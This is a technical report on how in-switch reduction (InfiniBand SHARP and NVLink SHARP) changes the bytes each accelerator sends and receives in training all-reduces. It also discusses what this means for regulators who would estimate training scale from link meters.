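# In-network reduction in switches and its effect on accelerator-side byte counts

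## Why training traffic is counted, and what a ring all-reduce sends

In-network reduction is the summing of data inside a network switch. In AI training, it applies to large arrays of numbers that accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that do most AI computation) have to add together at every step. Accelerators otherwise do the adding themselves, passing partial sums from one to the next. With in-network reduction, each accelerator sends its array to the switch once and receives only the sum. The result is the same apart from rounding, but fewer bytes cross each accelerator's link, about half as many in large groups. Engineers want this for speed. It also matters to anyone estimating the scale of AI training from traffic on accelerators' links, because the byte count for the same training step can differ by up to about a factor of two depending on whether the switch does the adding.

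### Data-parallel training and its collective operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error and computes the gradient, which contains one number per parameter giving the rate at which the error changes with that parameter. It then shifts each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. Training a large model on a single accelerator would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many. The simplest way is data-parallel training, in which every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch.

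Each accelerator then has a gradient that reflects only its own examples. If each applied only its own gradient, their copies of the model would differ after one step. The error on a batch is a sum over its examples, so the gradient for the whole batch is the sum of the accelerators' gradients. The accelerators therefore add their gradients, number by number, and all apply the same total.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that follows training data from text to network traffic, works through an example with eight GPUs and a model about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The batch holds 524,288 tokens (fragments of words). Each GPU processes 65,536 of them in two passes and keeps a running total of its gradients, so the group communicates once per update. At two bytes per value, each GPU contributes a 256 MB array to the sum. The array's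 size depends on the number of parameters, not the number of tokens. If each GPU made ten passes before the update, it would do five times the computation, but the array would still be 256 MB.

A communication step in which a whole group of accelerators takes part is a collective operation. Write N for the number of accelerators in the group and M for the payload, the size in bytes of the full array on which the operation works. In an all-reduce, every member contributes an array of M bytes and every member ends with the elementwise sum. NVIDIA's *Operations*, a page in the guide to the company's collective-operation library NCCL, gives the formal version, which in this notation is

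S[i] = V₀[i] + V₁[i] + … + V₍N−1₎[i],

where Vₖ is the array that member k starts with and S is the array that all of them finish with. A reduce-scatter computes the same sum but leaves each member with a different 1/N of it. In an all-gather nobody adds anything: each member starts with 1/N of an array and ends with the whole. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather is equivalent to an all-reduce, as NVIDIA notes in the same guide, and the ring algorithm depends on exactly this.

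Accelerators sum other data as well as gradients. When a model is too big for one chip, developers may also use tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several accelerators. According to Avesani and colleagues, this typically takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Their twelve-layer example therefore needs 48 all-reduces of about 50 MB for every mini-batch, compared with a single 256 MB all-reduce of gradients per update. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different accelerators and needs no sums of its own, because each accelerator only passes its results to the next.

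### Links inside a server and between servers

These operations run over two kinds of link. Inside a server, and in newer systems across a whole rack, Nvidia's accelerators exchange data over NVLink, usually through switch chips called NVSwitch. Between servers, data leaves through a network card and crosses either InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers, or Ethernet, commonly with RoCE, a protocol that lets network cards read and write the memory of remote machines directly. NVLink is much faster. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) reports that each GPU in Nvidia's DGX A100 server has 2,400 gigabits per second of bandwidth in each direction over NVLink and 200 over its network card. Developers therefore keep the frequent all-reduces of tensor parallelism on NVLink and run the less frequent gradient all-reduce between servers.

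Both kinds of link let an accelerator send and receive at full speed at the same time, and the algorithms below rely on that. The traffic on one accelerator's link is therefore measured by two numbers, bytes sent and bytes received. Suppliers often add the two directions when they quote a speed. For example, the 600 gigabytes per second usually given for NVLink on the A100 is 300 each way. Comparing a one-way count with a two-way specification therefore introduces a factor of two that is unrelated to the switches.

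A single all-reduce can also send bytes over both NVLink and the network. *NetReduce* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a common arrangement for servers with several GPUs: a reduce-scatter inside each server, then a sum across servers in which each GPU handles only its own segment, then an all-gather inside each server. With 16 servers of 8 GPUs and a ring algorithm at every step, each GPU sends 1.75M over NVLink and about 0.23M through its network card. The total of 1.98M is what each GPU would send in one flat ring of 128 GPUs, but a meter on the network card alone would miss most of it.

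### Why regulators might want meters

Training traffic interests regulators because frontier training needs fast communication among many accelerators. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer could report truthfully on some of its chips and leave out others, so anyone checking a claim about a training run has to know which chips worked on it together. They suggest that where the risk is high enough, a regulator might also cap the number of accelerators that may connect to one another, or the bandwidth between them. Checking that a cluster stays within such a cap, and deciding whether to change the cap, requires measuring how much data the chips exchange. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that US policy has already used a bandwidth threshold in Executive Order 14110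 of 2023, since revoked, which set reporting duties for cloud providers whose clusters exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking.

Accelerators already have performance counters, which tally arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data moved over the interconnect so that engineers can find faults and bottlenecks. But the chip's user controls these counters and can reset them, so they are poor evidence about that user. The "secure meter" that O'Gara and colleagues propose would count much the same quantities, including the volume of data leaving the chip, but the user could not control it. It could be reset only on permitted occasions, such as the renewal of a licence, and a protected part of the chip could read it and certify that the figures came from that chip unaltered. Nvidia's H100 has counters for NVLink and for PCIe, the connection to the rest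 of the server. Ansari judges that adapting such counters would be the cheapest route to metering but the weakest against a determined adversary, since firmware interfaces give access to them. He classes on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips have it. A secure meter would guarantee only that the byte count is accurate. The count's implications for the training run would still depend on how the accelerators carried out their sums.

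### The ring all-reduce, step by step

The ring is the usual method for large arrays. In *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* (2009), Patarasuk and Yuan built it from known parts, a ring reduce-scatter followed by a ring all-gather, and showed that it moves as little data as possible.

In a ring all-reduce with four accelerators, A, B, C and D, each accelerator has an array of M bytes and cuts it into four segments, a, b, c and d, of M/4 bytes each. The accelerators form a logical ring in which A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. In every round, each accelerator sends one segment to the next accelerator in the ring and receives another from the previous one.

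| Round | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to D | D sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adding) | d | a | b | c |
| 2 (adding) | c | d | a | b |
| 3 (adding) | b | c | d | a |
| 4 (copying) | a | b | c | d |
| 5 (copying) | d | a | b | c |
| 6 (copying) | c | d | a | b |

In round 1, B sends its version of segment a to C. C adds its own version and sends the partial sum to D in round 2. D adds its version and sends the result to A in round 3, and A adds the last contribution, which completes segment a. The other three segments make the same trip at the same time from different starting points, so B holds the finished b, C the finished c and D the finished d. This completes the reduce-scatter. In rounds 4 to 6, the finished segments go round again without any adding. For example, A sends a to B, B sends it to C, and C sends it to D. After round 6, A, B, C and D each hold all four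 finished segments.

Each accelerator has sent one segment in each of six rounds, which comes to 6 × M/4, or 1.5M, and it has received the same amount. With N accelerators there are N − 1 rounds of adding and N − 1 of copying, each with segments of M/N bytes, so

bytes sent = bytes received = 2(N − 1)/N × M.

In a ring all-reduce of an M-byte buffer across N accelerators, each accelerator sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N × M bytes. That is M in each direction for two accelerators, 1.75M for eight, about 1.97M for 64 and about 1.998M for 1,024. The amount never reaches 2M, and it hardly changes with group size beyond a few dozen accelerators. A reduce-scatter or an all-gather moves half as much, (N − 1)/N × M in each direction.

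A ring all-reduce needs more rounds as the group grows, and each round adds a start-up delay. For small arrays, these delays outweigh the transfer time, and other schedules are faster. On the 128-processor cluster that Patarasuk and Yuan tested, the ring was faster than the established method for arrays above 256 KB. Gradient arrays run from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, well within the range where the ring is faster.

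### Why the endpoints cannot do better on average

No schedule can send less per accelerator, on average, than a ring all-reduce as long as the accelerators do all the adding. Patarasuk and Yuan prove by induction on N that if N processes each hold a single number, at least 2(N − 1) transfers must take place before all of them have the sum. A shorter argument gives the same figure. When the transfers are put in order of time, one of them is the first to leave some accelerator, A, with the complete sum. By then each of the other N − 1 accelerators must have sent something, or its number could not be in A's total. None of those others has the complete sum yet, so each must still receive at least one transfer. That makes at least N − 1 transfers up to that moment and at least N − 1 after it.

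An array is many such numbers, each with its own sum, so the group must send at least 2(N − 1)M in total. On average, each accelerator sends at least 2(N − 1)/N × M and receives the same amount. The ring sends exactly this minimum. In the example, segment a took six transfers, which is 2 × (4 − 1).

The proof assumes that the values are independent and that nobody compresses them on the way. If the training software sends one byte per value instead of two, the traffic halves, but so does M. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *On the Computation Rate of All-Reduce*, observe that the ring is optimal only among schemes that treat each sum separately. They leave open whether encoding several sums jointly could do better, even for three nodes, where their bounds put the minimum each node must send between M and 4M/3 (the ring sends 4M/3). They know of no network in which such coding helps, and the literature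 they survey uses only separate schemes, so this report treats the ring's figure as the minimum.

This minimum applies to the average across accelerators, and a single accelerator can send less. In a tree all-reduce, partial sums travel up the branches to a root and the result travels back down. The total is still 2(N − 1)M, but an accelerator at the tip of a branch sends M, while one with two branches below it sends 3M. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* deliberately creates a similar imbalance with a schedule for groups in which one server has lost part of its network capacity. The accelerator with the slow link sends M and receives M, and the others send more to compensate, which would be about 1.86M each in a group of eight. A count of M at one accelerator therefore doesn't prove that a switch did the adding.

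The same paper proves that in an all-reduce every accelerator must send at least M, because its own values exist nowhere else at the start, and receive at least M, because the result depends on values it does not have.

### Payload and link bytes

The payload M is a property of the model and the training method. Link bytes, the bytes that actually cross one accelerator's link in each direction, depend also on the group size and on the way the group carries out the operation. For the 256 MB gradient array on eight GPUs, the formulas that Avesani and colleagues give for three methods lead to these figures:

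| Method | Each accelerator sends | All eight send |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends the whole array to everyone else | 1,792 MB | 14,336 MB |
| Ring | 448 MB | 3,584 MB |
| Binary tree | 256 to 768 MB, on average 448 MB | 3,584 MB |

The payload is 256 MB in every row. Real links carry somewhat more than the table shows, because packets have headers and networks sometimes resend data. For the large messages of training, Avesani and colleagues put this overhead at a few percent between servers under good conditions and at roughly 5 to 10 percent on PCIe. The overhead on NVLink is harder to determine because the design is proprietary, but none of these overheads comes close to doubling the traffic.

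Engineers who test these systems routinely convert between the two quantities. Nvidia's benchmark for NCCL reports one speed that is payload divided by time, and a second, the "bus bandwidth", for comparison with what the hardware can carry. The program calculates the bus bandwidth from the first speed and does not measure traffic on the link. A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, gives the multiplier as 2(N − 1)/N for an all-reduce and (N − 1)/N for an all-gather or a reduce-scatter.

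A regulator with a meter would have to work back from link bytes to payload, and would need to know which factor to divide by. Suppose a meter records 448 MB sent by one of eight accelerators during a gradient all-reduce. If they used a ring, the payload was 256 MB, which at two bytes per value means a model of 128 million parameters. If a switch did the adding, each accelerator may have sent its array just once, in which case the payload was 448 MB and the model has 224 million parameters.

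A switch can reduce the bytes each accelerator sends and receives because it does the adding outside the accelerators. Each accelerator sends its array of M bytes to the switch once. The switch adds the N arrays and copies the sum to every port, so each accelerator also receives M bytes. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to groups of accelerators that do their own adding. In those groups, every transfer is sent by one accelerator and received by another. A summing switch needs N transfers up and N down, each of M bytes, which is slightly more than the ring's equivalent of 2(N − 1), but the accelerators send only the N upward transfers and receive only the N downward ones.

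Liu and colleagues, who built a prototype for Ethernet, give the same reduction, from 2(N − 1)/N × M per node to M. Nvidia offers the function as SHARP in its InfiniBand switches and as NVLink SHARP, or NVLS, in NVSwitch. How close a system gets to M depends on its design. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives (1 + 1/N) × M for an all-reduce with NVLS. For the eight GPUs and their 256 MB, that would be 288 MB instead of the ring's 448 MB.

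## Reduction inside InfiniBand switches

When a few accelerators share one switch, it receives every array and can add them all. A large training cluster has far more accelerators than any switch has ports, so its network needs many switches, and no leaf switch receives all the arrays. The Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) therefore spreads the adding over a tree of switches. Mellanox, the InfiniBand manufacturer that Nvidia acquired in 2020, introduced SHARP in 2016.

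### The tree and its manager

InfiniBand clusters commonly use a fat tree, in which servers plug into leaf switches and a higher layer of switches connects the leaf switches. In *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation Protocol (SHArP)*, Graham, Bureddy and colleagues lay a logical tree over such a network. The servers are the leaves of this tree, and the branching points are aggregation nodes, which do the adding and are usually units inside the switches.

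Suppose eight servers take part, four on each of two leaf switches, which are both connected to one upper switch. Each server sends its array to its leaf switch in messages whose header gives the number format, the number of elements and the operation (in training, a sum). The aggregation node in each leaf switch waits for data from all four servers, adds it and sends one array of partial sums to the upper switch. The upper switch, which is the root of the tree, adds the two arrays and sends a copy of the total to each leaf switch, which sends a copy to each of its four servers.

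In Mellanox's first version of this scheme, the switch chip contains a virtual network adapter with an arithmetic unit behind it. Servers address their messages to that adapter much as they would to another machine. The unit collects all its inputs before adding them and always adds them in the same order, because rounding makes floating-point sums depend on the order and engineers want repeated runs to give identical results.

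A job rarely occupies the whole cluster, so its software registers a group of participating servers, and SHARP trims the tree to the part the group needs. If all eight servers were on one leaf switch, that switch would be the root and no data would go higher.

A central program, the Aggregation Manager, decides which jobs may use the trees. Switches have little memory for partial sums, and without quotas two jobs could each hold memory the other needed, so neither would finish. The manager gives each job a quota, which the switches enforce. It used to build all its trees at start-up and assign jobs to them. According to NVIDIA, since version 3.4 of the software it has by default built trees for each job and deleted them when the job ended, while trying to keep links and switches free for later jobs. If too little is free, it returns "No resources" and the job has to do the reduction at the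 endpoints.

### Low-latency and streaming modes

Mellanox designed the first version for scientific simulations, which often need the sum of a few numbers very quickly. A switch could add at most 256 bytes per operation. On 128 servers, Graham and colleagues found that it cut the time for an eight-byte all-reduce from 6.01 to 2.83 microseconds. The software split longer arrays into many small operations and ran several at once, which cut the time for a 4,096-byte all-reduce from 46.93 to 14.48 microseconds. A 256 MB gradient array would need a million such operations.

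This low-latency mode sends short results down the tree twice. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (Graham, Levi and colleagues, 2020) explains that one copy travels by multicast, which is fast but does not guarantee delivery, and the other travels over a reliable connection in case the first is lost. An endpoint therefore receives about twice as many bytes as it sends. The duplicate adds almost no overhead at eight bytes, and *Towards A Data Centric System Architecture* (2017) reports that multicast cut the time of an eight-byte all-reduce on 128 servers by 16%. For a large array, a second copy would halve the usable bandwidth.

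Gradients need the other mode, streaming aggregation, which Mellanox added in its next generation of switches. Each server sends its array as a stream of packets. Once packets for the same stretch of the array have arrived from all of a switch's children, the switch adds them and forwards the result while later packets are still arriving. Inside the chip, small adding units are chained along the ports, and each adds its own ports' data to the running sum from its neighbour. The switch also advertises its free buffer space to each sender, so that senders don't transmit packets it would have to drop. The total is sent back down the tree once, over reliable connections, and each switch makes one copy per child.

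A stream occupies a switch's buffers until data from the slowest server arrives, so the group locks the tree before it starts. Every member sends a request up a low-latency tree with the same shape. If any switch on the way is busy, the root reports failure and the switches release whatever they had reserved. A lock can cover a fixed number of operations, or all of them on a system that runs one job at a time.

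In tests by Graham and colleagues, streaming became the faster mode between 4 and 8 KB, or at about 16 KB when the tree had to be locked first. A 256 MB gradient array is more than ten thousand times larger than even the 16 KB threshold, so the byte counts below are for streaming.

### Four generations

NVIDIA distinguishes four generations of SHARP, one for each recent generation of InfiniBand switches.

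| Generation | Switches | Port speed | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch-IB 2 | 100 Gb/s | Small messages, for several jobs at once |
| 2 | Quantum | 200 Gb/s | Large arrays by streaming, for one job at a time |
| 3 | Quantum-2 | 400 Gb/s | Large arrays for several jobs at once |
| 4 | Quantum-X800 | 800 Gb/s | 8-bit floating-point numbers, reduce-scatter |

The second generation made SHARP useful for training. It introduced streaming and support for 16-bit numbers, a common format for gradients, whereas the 2016 hardware could sum only 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that SHARP is ready for production on the third-generation switches and that many training clusters use it.

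The number of jobs that can use in-network reduction at the same time depends on the switch. According to NVIDIA's current manual, a Quantum switch supports one active streaming tree, while Quantum-2 supports one per port. If two identical training jobs share a Quantum switch and one keeps the tree locked, the other has to do its additions at its endpoints. Its network cards then carry up to twice the bytes for the same sums.

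The fourth generation extends SHARP to other collective operations. A September 2026 NVIDIA datasheet lists reduce-scatter and "ScatterGather" among the additions, and a reply in *Can SHARP ReduceScatter Handle Different Receive Sizes per Process?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, indicates that reduce-scatter and all-gather will work only on these newest switches. Both are central to sharded training, in which each accelerator stores only part of the model. The switches also have more ports, 144 each, so two layers of them can connect 10,368 network cards and sum their data in only two levels of adding. The datasheet covers more models than the software supports, as the manual restricts SHARP on this generation to the Q34xx-RA switches.

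### What each endpoint sends and receives

With a tree of switches, the count at each endpoint is the same as with a single switch. An endpoint in a streaming all-reduce sends each segment of its array to its leaf switch once and later receives each segment of the total once, so

bytes sent = bytes received = M.

An endpoint's byte count does not depend on the group size, because another member's array adds work only for the switches. The ring's count, 2(N − 1)/N × M, is equal to this for two endpoints, 1.75 times it for eight and nearly twice it for large groups. Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Collective Operations*, give the saving as a factor of two, which is the limit for large groups. *Flare* (2021), a proposal for a more flexible switch, and NVIDIA give the same figure.

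When each server has several accelerators, the payload and group size for the network step differ from M and N for the whole operation. In Liu and colleagues' arrangement of 16 servers with 8 GPUs each, the network cards carry only the sum across servers, so the payload at each card is M/8 and the group size is 16. If SHARP replaces the ring in that step, each card sends 0.125M instead of 0.23M, a fall of 47%. Traffic over NVLink stays at 1.75M, so the accelerator's total over both kinds of link falls only from 1.98M to 1.875M, or about 5%. The factor of two therefore applies to the part of the operation that the InfiniBand switches take over, which here is a small share of the bytes.

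M also has to be the size of the array in the format sent over the link. Adding many 8-bit numbers can produce sums that don't fit in 8 bits, and accelerators avoid this by keeping running totals in a wider format. A tree of switches has to send those running totals from one switch to the next. Hoefler and colleagues point out that if endpoints send wider numbers to preserve accuracy, they lose the saving, since doubling the width doubles the bytes. Endpoints could send narrow numbers and let the switches widen them, but then the upward traffic between switches would at least double.

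### What crosses the links between switches

Each switch in the tree sends one summed array to its parent, however many arrays it receives from below. How much traffic this saves between switches, compared with a ring, depends on the order of the servers in the ring. Suppose there are 64 servers, 16 on each of four leaf switches, with a single switch above them. In a ring, each server sends 1.97M to its neighbour. Only one of the 16 transfers from each leaf switch goes up to the top switch if the ring passes through all the servers on one leaf switch before moving to the next, but all 16 do if every server's neighbour is on a different leaf switch.

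| Method | Each server sends | Each leaf switch sends upward |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP | M | M |
| Ring, neighbours grouped by leaf switch | 1.97M | 1.97M |
| Ring, every neighbour on another leaf switch | 1.97M | 31.5M |

Downward traffic equals upward traffic in every row. Compared with a well-ordered ring, SHARP roughly halves the traffic between switches, as it does at the endpoints. Hoefler and colleagues make this comparison on a larger fat tree, where the ring uses as many links as the reduction tree but data has to go around it twice.

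Larger claimed reductions come from comparisons with less efficient methods. Graham and colleagues write in the 2016 paper that the data volume falls by up to a factor of 18 at each level of the tree. Their switch has 36 ports, 18 facing down and 18 facing up, so a leaf switch can merge 18 arrays into one. The factor compares the traffic above the switch with the traffic below it, but a good ring wouldn't send all 18 arrays upward either.

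A ring stays well ordered only if the software knows where the servers are and the scheduler has kept them together. SHARP depends less on placement. Even in the extreme case of one server per leaf switch, where the leaf switches have nothing to sum, each sends M upward, compared with just under 2M for a ring.

### Speed measurements

The most detailed test of streaming aggregation is a 2020 study by Graham and colleagues, in which the manufacturer evaluated its own product. The main system had 64 servers on four leaf switches, joined by one upper switch. The engineers ran a standard all-reduce benchmark with one process per server and calculated bandwidth by dividing the message size by the time taken. They compared this with an ordinary transfer between two servers and with a host-based all-reduce, in which the servers' processors did a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.

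Streaming aggregation reached up to 96% of the speed of an ordinary transfer. It was about twice as fast as the host-based method for 4 KB messages and 4.8 times as fast for 256 MB. The connection between processor and network card limited these servers to just over 100 Gb/s, so the engineers repeated the test on eight newer servers that could use the full 200 Gb/s. The all-reduce on those servers peaked at 190 Gb/s, which is 95% of the network's bandwidth and about 4.5 times the host-based rate.

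Gains on whole applications were smaller. A translation model in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, ran about 10% faster than with a ring on four servers with one network card each, and 3.7% faster with two cards each. The share of run time spent on reduction fell from 28% to 20%. The paper's headline figure of 18% comes from two other models, on 24 and 32 servers with four parallel networks, which it mentions but does not analyse. Nvidia later reported a similar gain for BERT, a language model from 2018, which trained 17% faster with the second generation.

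These tests all measure time rather than bytes, and the two can differ widely. On eight servers, a bandwidth-optimal method at the endpoints sends 1.75 times as many bytes as SHARP, yet the host-based all-reduce took about 4.5 times as long. It ran at roughly 43 Gb/s, when a 200 Gb/s link would have allowed 114 Gb/s. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than sending fewer bytes, probably from sparing the processors the work of adding and copying. In the performance model of Hoefler and colleagues, an 8 GiB all-reduce takes 352 milliseconds with a ring and 151 with reduction in the switches. That is a factor of 2.3, which is also more than the byte count would suggest. They add that if communication takes up 20% of each training step, the whole step gets only about 11% faster.

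The running time does limit the byte count, however. At 190 Gb/s of payload on a 200 Gb/s link, the link could carry at most 1.05M in each direction during the all-reduce. Each server must also have sent and received at least M, as in any all-reduce. Each of those eight servers therefore sent and received between M and 1.05M, well below the 1.75M of a ring. This evidence is indirect but strong, because no link can carry more than its capacity.

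### Studies that counted bytes

No published study appears to have compared one cluster's port counters with SHARP on and off. The comparison would need no special equipment, since InfiniBand ports already count traffic and NVIDIA's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation* lists options for dumping separate SHARP counters. Two studies have used port counters to measure similar functions.

*SwitchAgg* (2019) put counters in the ports of a prototype switch and compared the data going in with the data coming out. The switch merged key-value pairs, such as word counts, and could combine two entries only if they had the same key. It reduced the data by anywhere from under 5% to over 99%, depending on how often keys repeated and how the switch stored them. These percentages don't apply to gradients, because every accelerator's array has the same positions, so the switch can always merge every entry.

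In *Network-Offloaded Bandwidth-Optimal Broadcast and Allgather for Distributed AI*, Khalilov, Nudelman and colleagues (2024) ran an all-gather on 188 servers and read the counters on every port of all 18 InfiniBand switches. They first used ordinary transfers between servers, then multicast, in which each server sent its data once and the switches made the copies. Over ten runs with 64 KiB messages, multicast cut total traffic by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Port counters therefore register the saving when switches do the copying, and SHARP uses the same kind of copying to send its totals down the tree. An all-gather involves no adding, so the upward half of the SHARP count is still inferred from the protocol's design and from the ceiling that the 2020 timings imply.

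## Reduction inside NVSwitch

NVSwitch, the chip that connects Nvidia's GPUs over NVLink, adds data differently from an InfiniBand switch. With SHARP on InfiniBand, each endpoint sends its array as a stream of messages and the switches handle the reduction. NVLink is a shared-memory network, so a program on one GPU can read or write an address in another GPU's memory, and the switch passes on the request and the reply. NVLink SHARP (NVLS) extends these reads and writes from one remote GPU to a whole group. The GPUs still direct the all-reduce themselves, through millions of small memory operations, which add some traffic. For an array of size M, each GPU in a group of eight sends and receives 1.125M, compared with M for an InfiniBand endpoint and 1.75M for a ring.

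### Reading and writing a whole group at once

To use NVLS, every GPU in the group sets aside a buffer of the same size, and the software maps all these buffers to one extra range of addresses. An address in that range refers to the same position in every GPU's buffer. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, the manual for the low-level instruction language of the company's GPUs, calls it a multimem address and defines three instructions for it:

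- multimem.ld_reduce loads the values at that position from all the GPUs, combines them (by adding them, for example) and returns one result to the GPU that issued the instruction.
- multimem.st stores one value at that position on all the GPUs.
- multimem.red combines one value with whatever each GPU already holds at that position.

An all-reduce needs only the multimem.ld_reduce and multimem.st instructions, and Jiang and colleagues trace the messages each one triggers. When GPU A executes multimem.ld_reduce, it sends a read request to the switch, which copies the request to every GPU in the group, including A. Each GPU's memory returns its data as it would for any other read, and the switch adds the results and returns a single sum to A. When A executes multimem.st, it sends one write to the switch, which copies it to every GPU.

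For floating-point numbers, one instruction handles at most 128 bits, or eight 16-bit values. The messages for each reduction request cross a link four times, going from A to the switch, from the switch to the group, back to the switch and back to A. Jiang and colleagues put each crossing at 250 nanoseconds, so the answer takes at least a microsecond. A therefore has to keep many requests in flight to fill its link, but this occupies only a small part of the chip. In *TokenWeave*, Gond, Kwatra and Ramjee (2025) found that four to eight of an H100's streaming multiprocessors, the units that execute its programs, were enough in most cases for near-optimal speed. They cite earlier systems without these instructions that reserved 16 to 20 or more for communication.

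### An all-reduce on eight GPUs

Suppose eight GPUs, A to H, must sum the 256 MB gradient array from the earlier example. The software cuts the array into eight 32 MB segments and assigns one to each GPU, segment a to A, segment b to B and so on. Jiang and colleagues divide the operation into four phases.

The first is a barrier, where each GPU signals that its array is ready and waits for all the others to do the same. Otherwise, the switch might read values that some GPU had not finished computing.

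In the second phase, GPU A reads segment a with about two million multimem.ld_reduce requests of 16 bytes each. For each request, the switch collects the values from all eight GPUs and returns their sum to A. The other seven GPUs do the same for their own segments at the same time. Each GPU then holds one fully summed segment, which is the result of a reduce-scatter.

The third phase is an all-gather. A executes multimem.st on its finished segment a, and the switch copies the segment to all eight GPUs. The other GPUs broadcast their segments in the same way. The fourth phase is another barrier, which keeps any GPU from using the result before all the writes have arrived.

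The barriers carry hardly any data. The other two phases load each GPU's link as follows:

| Phase | Each GPU sends | Each GPU receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and adding | 256 MB | 32 MB |
| Broadcasting | 32 MB | 256 MB |
| Total | 288 MB | 288 MB |

GPU A sends 256 MB in the reading phase because each of the eight GPUs, including A, requests the sum of a different 32 MB segment, and A has to supply its own values for all eight. It receives 256 MB in the broadcast phase because all eight finished segments arrive over its link, including the one it just sent.

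### Where the extra 1/N comes from

With N GPUs, each segment has M/N bytes. A GPU answers requests for N segments and broadcasts one, so

bytes sent = N × M/N + M/N = (1 + 1/N) × M.

It receives the sum of one segment and then the broadcasts of N segments, which gives the same total.

The M/N comes from sending the sum to A and back before the switch broadcasts it. Once the switch has added the eight values at an address in segment a, it could copy the sum to every GPU immediately. But A requested the sum with a load, and a load must deliver its result to a register, a small store inside the GPU that issued it. A then sends the sum back up to the switch for broadcasting. SHARP avoids this round trip because the root of its tree sends the total straight back down. Jiang and colleagues propose an NVLink switch that would start the reads itself, reducing the count to M.

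NVIDIA gives the same count in an article on the H100's switch. With NVLS, each GPU's interface handles 2N + 2 operations, which NVIDIA calls approximately half of the 4N needed when the GPUs do the adding. If one operation is the transfer of one segment in either direction, 2N + 2 operations move (1 + 1/N) × M each way. The 4N figure is slightly too high for a ring, which needs only 4(N − 1) because no GPU sends anything to itself. For eight GPUs, NVLS reduces the count from 28 operations to 18, or by 36%.

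| GPUs | NVLS, each way | Ring, each way | NVLS as a share of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5M | 1.0M | 150% |
| 3 | 1.333M | 1.333M | 100% |
| 8 | 1.125M | 1.75M | 64% |
| 72 | 1.014M | 1.972M | 51% |

With three GPUs, each GPU sends as many bytes using NVLS as it would in a ring, and with two it sends more. In a two-GPU ring, each GPU sends half of its array to the other, adds the half it receives to the half it kept, and then sends the result, M in all. With NVLS, each GPU sends its whole array to the switch, including the half whose sum it will get back, and then sends that finished half, 1.5M in all. The saving approaches one half only in large groups, such as the 72 GPUs that one NVLink network connects in Nvidia's current rack-sized systems.

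In-switch reduction lowers the bytes a GPU sends and the bytes it receives for different reasons. With eight GPUs, each GPU sends M in the reading phase, slightly more than the 0.875M it would send in the adding half of a ring. It still sends less overall because it broadcasts its finished segment once instead of taking part in seven rounds of copying. It receives less because the switch does the adding, so one segment of finished sums arrives instead of the seven segments of partial sums that a ring would deliver.

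Converting link bytes to payload therefore requires a separate factor for NVLS. In the earlier example of a meter that records 448 MB at one of eight accelerators, the payload with NVLS would be 398 MB, or 199 million parameters. For the 48 tensor-parallel all-reduces in Avesani and colleagues' example, each of eight GPUs would send about 4.2 GB per mini-batch with a ring and 2.7 GB with NVLS.

### Other all-reduces through the same switch

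The figure of (1 + 1/N) × M applies to the four-phase method. Software can also use the same instructions in ways that move more bytes through each GPU, even though the switch still does the adding. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) analyses NVSHMEM, an Nvidia library that lets GPUs read and write each other's memory from inside a running program. It calls the four-phase method "two-shot" and lists a "one-shot" alternative whose total traffic grows with N² instead of N. In the one-shot method, each GPU reads the sum of the whole array for itself, which removes the need for a broadcast but requires every GPU to supply its array N times. With eight GPUs, each would send 8M and receive M. For the 256 MB array, that is 2,048 MB sent, far more than with a ring. For very small arrays, the extra bytes matter little and skipping a phase saves time.

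The bytes each GPU sends can also fall to M even when the GPUs do all the adding. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* describes a method in which the switch only copies data. Each GPU sends every other GPU the segment that the recipient is responsible for, adds the segments it receives to its own, and broadcasts the finished segment through the switch. With eight GPUs, each sends seven segments and then one, or M in total. It receives seven segments and then the whole result, or 1.875M.

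NVIDIA gives this method's traffic as twice the array size, compared with (4N − 4)/N times for a ring of N GPUs. The ring figure counts both directions. Counted the same way, the steps just described come to 2.875 times the array size for eight GPUs, so the article seems to understate the traffic. The method's main advantage is speed with small arrays, because it takes two communication steps for any number of GPUs, while a ring of eight takes 14. A meter would show clearly unequal byte counts for the two directions.

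### Why "bus bandwidth" can exceed the speed of the link

The same difference in bytes distorts the bus bandwidth that Nvidia's NCCL tests calculate from the elapsed time. For a ring, the result matches what each GPU really sends. With NVLS, each GPU sends (1 + 1/N) × M, but the program still applies the ring's factor. The bus bandwidth is then too high by

2(N − 1)/N ÷ (1 + 1/N) = 2(N − 1)/(N + 1),

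which is 1.56 for eight GPUs and 1.95 for 72.

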